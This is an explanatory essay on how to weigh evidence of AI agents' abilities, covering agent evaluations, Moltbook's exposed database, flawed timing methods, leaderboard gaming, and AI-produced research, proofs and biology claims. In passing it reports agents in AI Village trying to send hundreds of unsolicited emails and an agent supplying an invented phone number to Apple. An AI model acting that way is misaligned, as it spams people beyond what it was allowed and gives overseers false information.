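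Dry runs reduce the risk that a broken set-up will cause a failure. They also let evaluators adjust the scaffold until it works on that task, which would make a success less likely to carry over to other tasks. A report should therefore state how many dry runs there were, how far they went and what changed afterwards.

Cost figures help readers judge whether a larger budget might have changed the result, and whether anyone could afford to repeat a success. A breakdown is more useful than a total. A spammer who checked Apple's replies less often would pay much closer to $25 per app, so the $1,000 total alone could make app spam seem more expensive than it would be.

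Released logs let outsiders check the evaluators' account and look for what they missed. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in full. Evaluators use software to help, but as Chen and colleagues point out, those tools can make mistakes and must be evaluated too. Studying the logs also only checks the analysis of one run, so it can't replace running the agent again.

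A later run wouldn't be quite the same test, because an agent with web access may succeed by finding a worked example, and more of these appear online every year. The released logs of CRUX #1 are now one such example. If a newer agent publishes an app without help, it may be more capable, or it may have had better instructions to copy.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend monitoring agents during the run, mainly to protect other people. In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might also have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.

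### Two research papers

The agents failed in the next CRUX trial, and its publication makes it less likely that the team reports only successes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed in character. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same problem, reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

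Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. But their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both of which mean rejection. The agents had abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

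The evaluators intervened three times, working around a bug in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking the agents to rewrite almost unreadable drafts. The last two interventions helped with the work being tested, which makes the rejections stronger evidence against the agents' capability.

Two failures in two attempts give an exact interval for the success rate of 0% to 84%, so the count alone proves little, but the details are stronger evidence. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so they did not fail for lack of money. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the scaffold its developer provides. It made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

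Other explanations are possible. The evaluators had put less effort into adapting the Codex set-up. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its abilities in AI research. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have led one of them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with more papers and newer models.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the trial. In a shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future trials.

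Twelve collaborators made forecasts before they saw any results, which offers some protection against hindsight bias. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The team then spent over a hundred hours on the logs, but its members still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

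## Public engagement

Few people read an agent's logs, and many more judge it by public engagement, such as views of a launch video, votes, followers, sign-ups, or stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. A view shows that a person or a program opened a page, and a vote shows that someone preferred one thing to another. Neither requires anyone to have given the agent a task and checked the result. A video of an agent booking a flight can collect ten million views whether or not the airline holds a reservation. The views therefore have a likelihood ratio near one, meaning they are about as likely if the agent failed as if it succeeded.

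Paid, repeated use is stronger evidence of capability than public attention alone. A traveller who pays for a booking agent every month learns whether its tickets are valid, and would probably cancel if they weren't. But renewals also depend on price, habit and the lack of an alternative, and a company may keep paying for software that its staff ignore. Even loyal customers may not know whether software or people do the work, as the allegations against the shopping app Nate suggest.

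### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold the CRUX team also used. Within days agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, inventing a secret language and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. The site reported 1.5 million registered agents.

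*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and change. It listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit registrations, so one person could create any number of agents with a short program. People could also post as an agent by sending an ordinary web request, and the site could not check whether a language model had written the text. The exposed access keys let outsiders take over any account, and outsiders could also rewrite other agents' posts until the operators closed the last gap on 1 February.

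Wiz concluded that Moltbook consisted largely of people running many bots each. The ratio of 88 agents to one owner is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it counts registrations, and most registered agents may never have posted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the site, found about 121,000 accounts that posted at least once in the first 40 days. It linked agents to 106,916 owners' handles on X (formerly Twitter), and all but eight of those handles had only one agent. However, one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the owners had a default picture and no description.

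According to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral Moltbook screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Researchers differ in how far they trust Moltbook's premise that only AI agents take part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no humans are involved in the interaction, while *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether this was true.

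### Li's timing method

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to identify which accounts people were steering. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. At first, Moltbook's instructions were for agents to visit every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person would post irregularly.

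The method has four steps:

1. Take every author with at least five posts, and ignore comments, since agents may write those in reaction to others.
2. List the gaps between one post and the next, leaving out gaps of less than a second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation.
4. Class authors below 0.5 as autonomous, authors above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

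If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 20 and 0.5 hours, the mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is about 8.5, so the coefficient is 1.6.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors over two weeks. Only 9,838 authors had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown that followed the security breach.

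| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Hostility to humans | mixed | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| "My human" | not classified | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
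| Secret language | not classified | 1.6-fold | unclear |

The phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's own instructions to agents, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with. Those instructions explain the theme without the timing evidence. For the other five, Li's main evidence is that none began with a clearly autonomous account, but the method could classify only four of the first authors. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so chance could easily explain the result.

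The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. Li takes them to show that these themes needed people to keep them going, but the themes could also have gone out of fashion, particularly on a site where most early accounts soon stopped posting.

### What irregular posting can mean

Li didn't know how any of the accounts were operated, so the method needed another check. If timing, content and ownership all revealed human influence, they should have agreed to some extent, but they didn't. Accounts with irregular timing were no more likely than regular ones to write promotional or task-like posts, or to belong to owners with throwaway X accounts. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 in both comparisons. Li suggests that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but it's equally possible that one or more of them doesn't capture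 it at all.

That left the shutdown as the main check. When the site came back, every agent needed a new access token. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that accounts operated by people returned first. But an owner had to reconnect every agent, including those that then posted on their own. A quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says that scheduled agents returned first because they didn't need reconnecting, which contradicts this explanation.

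The shutdown may also have made regular accounts look irregular, because Li describes no step that removes the long gap it left in the record. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after. With a single gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, its coefficient is about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced range. Li's start and end times put the shutdown at about 68 hours, which would raise the coefficient to 1.9. Any account that posted before the shutdown and again soon after the restart has such a gap, which may partly explain why the early returners scored as irregular.

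Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. In the three-day windows after the restart, which exclude the shutdown, the autonomous share was 47.9% at first and 39.3% later, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. Li attributes the difference to irregularity that shows only over longer periods, which may be part of the reason.

Ordinary automation can also produce uneven gaps. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists several causes: an agent may wake because another agent mentioned it, retry after hitting a limit, stop when its owner shuts a laptop, or visit the site and decide not to post. If an agent posts on a fraction q of its visits, independently each time, its coefficient is √(1 − q), so it must post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. The site also changed its instructions during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies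 and found that the interval between visits dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted on every visit for 40 hours under the old schedule and 40 hours under the new one would score about 1.2 without any human intervention.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic as Li but drew the opposite conclusion. They found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting accounts and took it as a sign of automation, because the accounts acted in bursts with gaps of under a second. They counted comments as well as posts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that a script can be as erratic as a person. Irregular timing is common whether a person or a script is controlling the account, so it does little to distinguish between them.

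The share of agents flagged as human-influenced depends on the test. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts, and about 4,200 of these agents had posted often enough for a timing test. Li's threshold flags 2,142 of them (51%) as human-influenced. A test for human habits, such as few posts at night and silences long enough for sleep, flags 942 (22%). The second test also has a weakness, because it assumes that owners keep US Eastern hours.

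Regular timing is better evidence, because few people would post on the hour day and night for a week. But it shows only that a machine did the posting, since an owner can tell an agent what to write and schedule the post. Owners also shape agents without prompting each post. In the matched pairs, 37 of 43 features of the agents' writing correlated with the owner's, including how often they mentioned cryptocurrency, though the strongest correlation was 0.17. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found much the same pattern after removing the agents that either test had flagged.

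The 54.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people were steering, but that doesn't show that the agents thought up the viral themes themselves. Li says the paper was rushed, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Still, readers of a Moltbook post could not tell whether an agent had chosen to write it, so even real posts did not support the claim that the agents were autonomous.

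### Shallow conversation and borrowed ideas

Zerhoudi and colleagues' study of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments bears on whether the agents were really socialising, regardless of who had set them going. Most posts got no comments, and when a post did get one, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. A program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs of messages it compared.

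Some of this shallowness may come from incomplete data, since the site made deeply nested comments hard to collect and the researchers retrieved only some of them. But two other studies found the same thing. *Agents in the Wild* covers 27,269 agents over nine days and reports that 4.1% of interaction was reciprocal and 88.8% of comments were shallow. Li's figure for reciprocity was 1.1%.

Moltbook's instructions explain much of how agents behaved on the site. Agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. The checklist included commenting from early on, but not upvoting, and 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. When the site capped what new agents could do on their first day, their activity that day fell by 88%. The account with the highest karma, the site's reputation score, had 235,000 points and four posts. Votes on Moltbook therefore don't measure even attention,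 which votes on a human site would.

Instructions may also explain the tone that impressed visitors. Lewis points out that OpenClaw's default personality file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that reads this line every time it starts is likely to write about its identity, so such writing is weak evidence of an inner life.

Still, both Li and Lewis think something new happened. Tens of thousands of agents, run by different people on different machines, read and answered one another in public, on a scale no experiment had approached. *Agents in the Wild* goes further and says that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion, but the evidence on human involvement leaves open whether this was spontaneous.

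Lewis makes a narrower case by following individual agents. One of them, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of these, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart, which rules out a person typing them. Another agent, AI-Noon, had described how Islamic scholars check a saying of the Prophet by examining everyone in the chain that passed it on. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using vocabulary from AI-Noon's posts, and it then applied the chain of transmission to the problem of how an agent can trust software or memories that others may have altered. A third agent later credited eudaemon_0 with the idea and extended it to its own memory files.

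Moltbook was only days old, so the models can't have learned about these exchanges in training, and the agents must have picked up the material while running. The first "consciousness" post that Li traced discussed error correction in several fields. An agent called Dominus probably wrote it, since Dominus wrote a post with a matching title. According to Lewis's timing figures, Dominus posted a 601-character comment that same night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software was therefore writing at least some of what appeared under that name, although Li had classed that post's author as irregular.

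Speed can't show who chose the subject. eudaemon_0's owner had it building a security tool for agents, which is probably why it wrote about security. Lewis picked three agents out of about 39,700 for close study, so the cases can't show how often agents borrowed ideas from each other in this way. They are decent evidence that an agent on a public site can take up another agent's idea and put it to a new use without a person typing the words. Lewis deliberately does not address consciousness.

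### Votes for the better answer

Votes carry more information when the voter has to compare two things. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is

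1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A system with a lead of 100 points wins about 64% of the time, and one with a lead of 20 points wins about 53%. The top systems on such a table can therefore differ so little that a single user would hardly notice.

The ratings measure what visitors like, which tends to be long, neatly formatted answers. In 2024 the operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Few visitors will run the code or check the sources in an answer before they vote. A vote on one answer is also weak evidence of whether an agent can complete a task such as changing a flight, which may take fifty steps.

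Developers can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for its new model Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating was for an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The released version ranked far lower once users had voted on it. Arena's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and they tightened the rules.

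Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many unnamed variants on the site and publish only the results they wanted, and they counted 27 such variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if all of them are equally good. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment doing so raised a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms.

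The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said they had published their policy on testing unreleased models the year before, and that it was open to every developer. They also pointed out that the 112% came from Arena-Hard, a separate automated benchmark, and not from votes on the site. They argued that a lucky score doesn't last, because a released model goes on collecting fresh votes. This answers the complaint about luck well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about data, because a model trained to suit the site's voters will keep doing well in fresh votes. The operators have since changed the default ranking to one that adjusts for length and formatting, which removes one easy way to please voters without giving better answers.

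### Counts for sale

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from voters. GitHub stars are easier to fake than Arena votes, and sellers offer them in bulk. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues (2024) searched the site's records from 2019 onwards for accounts that behaved like paid ones, such as those that starred a project and did almost nothing else. They found that suspected fake starring surged in 2024. Most of the suspect stars went to short-lived projects that spread malicious software, but some appeared to promote real products. For those projects, the fake stars brought extra attention for less than two months and then became a burden.

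Comments are just as easy to manufacture. Li found that four accounts on Moltbook had written 32% of all the comments collected up to 5 February, and had posted nearly all of theirs on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator was running them from a script. The number of comments that week was therefore weak evidence of a lively society of agents, because a large share came from those four accounts.

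## Creative and research output

A high count of views or stars shows at best that a work attracted attention. Examining the work itself, whether a poem, a proof or a research paper, can reveal more. Four properties bear on what the agent behind it can do: whether people like the work, whether it is new, whether it is correct (or, for a program or a molecule, does what its maker intended), and whether the agent or a person made the choices that gave it its value.

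A work can have one of these properties and lack the rest. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, a specialist whose catalogue listed the problems as open, objected straight away. By "open" he meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was still useful. Checking the proofs would not have exposed Weil's mistake, which was about who had solved the problems and when.

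Each property therefore needs its own check. Ratings from readers who don't know who produced a work can show whether people like it. Novelty requires a search of earlier work, and even a thorough search cannot prove that no precedent exists. Correctness requires a proof, an experiment or some other test that the work could fail. To judge authorship, an outsider needs the logs and a record of what people contributed, including which of the agent's attempts they threw away.

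### Stories and poems

Fiction has no correct answer to check, so studies of it mostly measure what readers like. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers trained in graduate writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both groups wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing their source.

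When the AI systems worked from a prompt alone, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the human writers). Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. A claim that experts like or dislike ChatGPT's fiction is therefore incomplete without a description of the version they read.

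The study provides little evidence about novelty, because the task was imitation. A model trained on everything an author published might do well by recombining the author's own phrases, and only a comparison with the books could rule that out. A good 450-word excerpt is also weak evidence that a system can write a novel, which needs a consistent plot and characters over hundreds of pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out the human work of turning raw output into publishable prose. Whoever does that work may make many of the choices that readers admire.

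Researchers can exclude human selection more easily with short poems. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) used the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten well-known poets, so nobody selected the best ones. Their 1,634 participants judged ten poems each and told human from machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Most participants seldom read poetry, and Porter and Machery suspect that they preferred the machine's poems because those were easier to understand. The ratings are good evidence of what casual readers enjoy, but people who read a lot of poetry might have rated the same poems differently.

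### Research ideas before and after execution

Readers can judge a poem by reading it, but an idea for an experiment also has to work in practice. In an earlier blind review, experts rated research proposals from a language model above those from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings held up after people carried out the ideas.

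The study recruited 43 researchers in language technology and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and then wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing which ideas had come from the agent. The scores below are averages on a scale of 1 to 10.

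| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 ideas, though, the differences after execution could be due to chance. If each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate observation, the human ideas are significantly ahead on every measure in the table except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project aren't independent, because they all depend on how that project happened to turn out.

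The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger. They dropped by between 1.0 and 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance on any of the four measures. Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before execution mostly predicted its score afterward poorly. Among the AI ideas, those that had sounded most exciting tended to do somewhat worse.

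The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether somebody has had the idea before. The reviewers who read only the proposals were probably responding in part to how fresh the ideas sounded. Language models may not be much help in judging novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models concentrate on technical soundness and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

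Of the 66 researchers who began the study, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. The study also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was an old model by 2026, and a newer one might propose better ideas. The result is still a reason to distrust claims about any model's research ability that rest on proposals alone.

### Research papers

People did the experiments in Si and colleagues' study. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, agents did all the engineering on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

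The paper about the personas of language models received 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. The paper about detecting changes in data received 2 for originality, 1 for quality and 2 for clarity. For the second paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

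The agent's individual results may well have been accurate. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Anyone who reran it would have confirmed the numbers, but it takes an expert to see that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Both groups of authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents responded poorly when problems arose with those hypotheses.

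The agents could send drafts to a subagent that reviewed them as a conference referee would. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. Both papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, so this is not evidence that the subagent could substitute for the expert. It would also have to be tested on good papers to show that it can recognise quality.

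Some developers have submitted agents' papers to conferences for blind review by people. One of three manuscripts by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, partly because reviewers disagree so much. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

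Outsiders can check an agent's research only if its developers release enough material. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a particular run. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and without it the same code can give a different result. Only 38% of the systems also came with any account of how their developers had checked that the findings were new.

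These percentages come from a small sample, and a second coder agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code. Ding and colleagues also looked at nine systems that use their own results to decide what to do next. They found an external check on the results inside that loop in only one, a materials research system that predates agents based on language models. Most of the others only reran their experiments. Such a system can complete many rounds of research without any outside evidence that its results are true.

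### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In Lean, the language used for the Erdős benchmark, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts the proof and the author hasn't added an extra axiom, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and readers don't have to trust the author, whether a person or a model.

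Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if somebody states the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to require that a, b and c be positive, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean will then accept a short, correct disproof of the formal statement, even though Fermat's theorem is unaffected.

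Errors can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a theorem's assumptions are contradictory, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. A mistaken definition can have a similar effect. A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement, its assumptions and the definitions it relies on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is why formal proof is useful when an agent produces more than people can review.

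A formal proof also doesn't show whether the result is new or who had the idea. Who had the idea became a matter of dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, and formalisation and verification took another 17.

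Under the official description of the prize, a proof of any one of four theorems qualifies. In two of them, smooth solutions always exist, and in the other two, they can break down. Anyone checking a formal proof therefore first has to establish which of the four, if any, it proves.

According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denied this. The Lean proof doesn't help resolve the dispute, because it would be equally valid whether the central idea came from the model or from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

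### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, is the much stronger statement that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, but the 7/8 result would still be a major advance if correct.

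OpenAI said it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settled one of them, the model succeeded on about 9%. This is not a reliable success rate, because the model may have solved other problems whose results OpenAI didn't judge significant enough to publish, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

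OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this figure describes a fixed procedure, and that the zeta result and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow it. People also edited the write-up of the zeta result to make it more readable. The three-hour figure may be accurate for an ordinary result in the collection, but it is poor evidence of how much computing power the most famous ones took.

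About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 results depend on readers to find any errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations, among other things. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's own audit found the error, that is a reason to trust the remaining manuscripts a little more.

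The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors that may be serious. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. In late November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals, which is mildly encouraging, although a flawed proof won't be withdrawn if nobody has read it carefully.

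The proofs can be hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. A mathematician writing in Information Age reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. None of this shows that the proofs are wrong, since an unreadable proof can be correct and a chatbot's answer is poor evidence either way. But mathematicians also want proofs to explain why something is true, and a proof that experts can't follow explains little to them, even if it passes Lean's check.

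It is also unclear who chose the questions. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not publish its prompts and did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more creative work than if it had only solved problems it was given. But some of the solutions would also be less impressive, because nobody had already tried and failed to find them. This concern doesn't apply to a result on the zeta function, since generations of mathematicians have tried to prove such results.

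### A dispute over an enzyme

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledges that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Outside laboratories can still test some products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that two such laboratories tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets. The results were Anthropic's own and had not been peer-reviewed, but some of the evidence that the proteins worked came from these laboratories.

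Anthropic's best-known biological claim is harder to assess. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

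One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic called the new system ART. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, so the claim of novelty covers only the repeats and another protein encoded nearby. Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory experiments that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs.

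That supports the claim that the repeats are not accidental, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. His comment is evidence of an expert's interest, but it doesn't establish what the enzyme does.

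Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. According to his account in Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group found the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published them. The group had also regularly used Claude for the previous three years to write code, draft manuscripts and do other tasks, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with it.

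Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the system was new to the published literature but not to the scientists who worked on it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field already knew about these systems. Mestre's group may deserve credit for finding the system first, even if Claude also found it independently.

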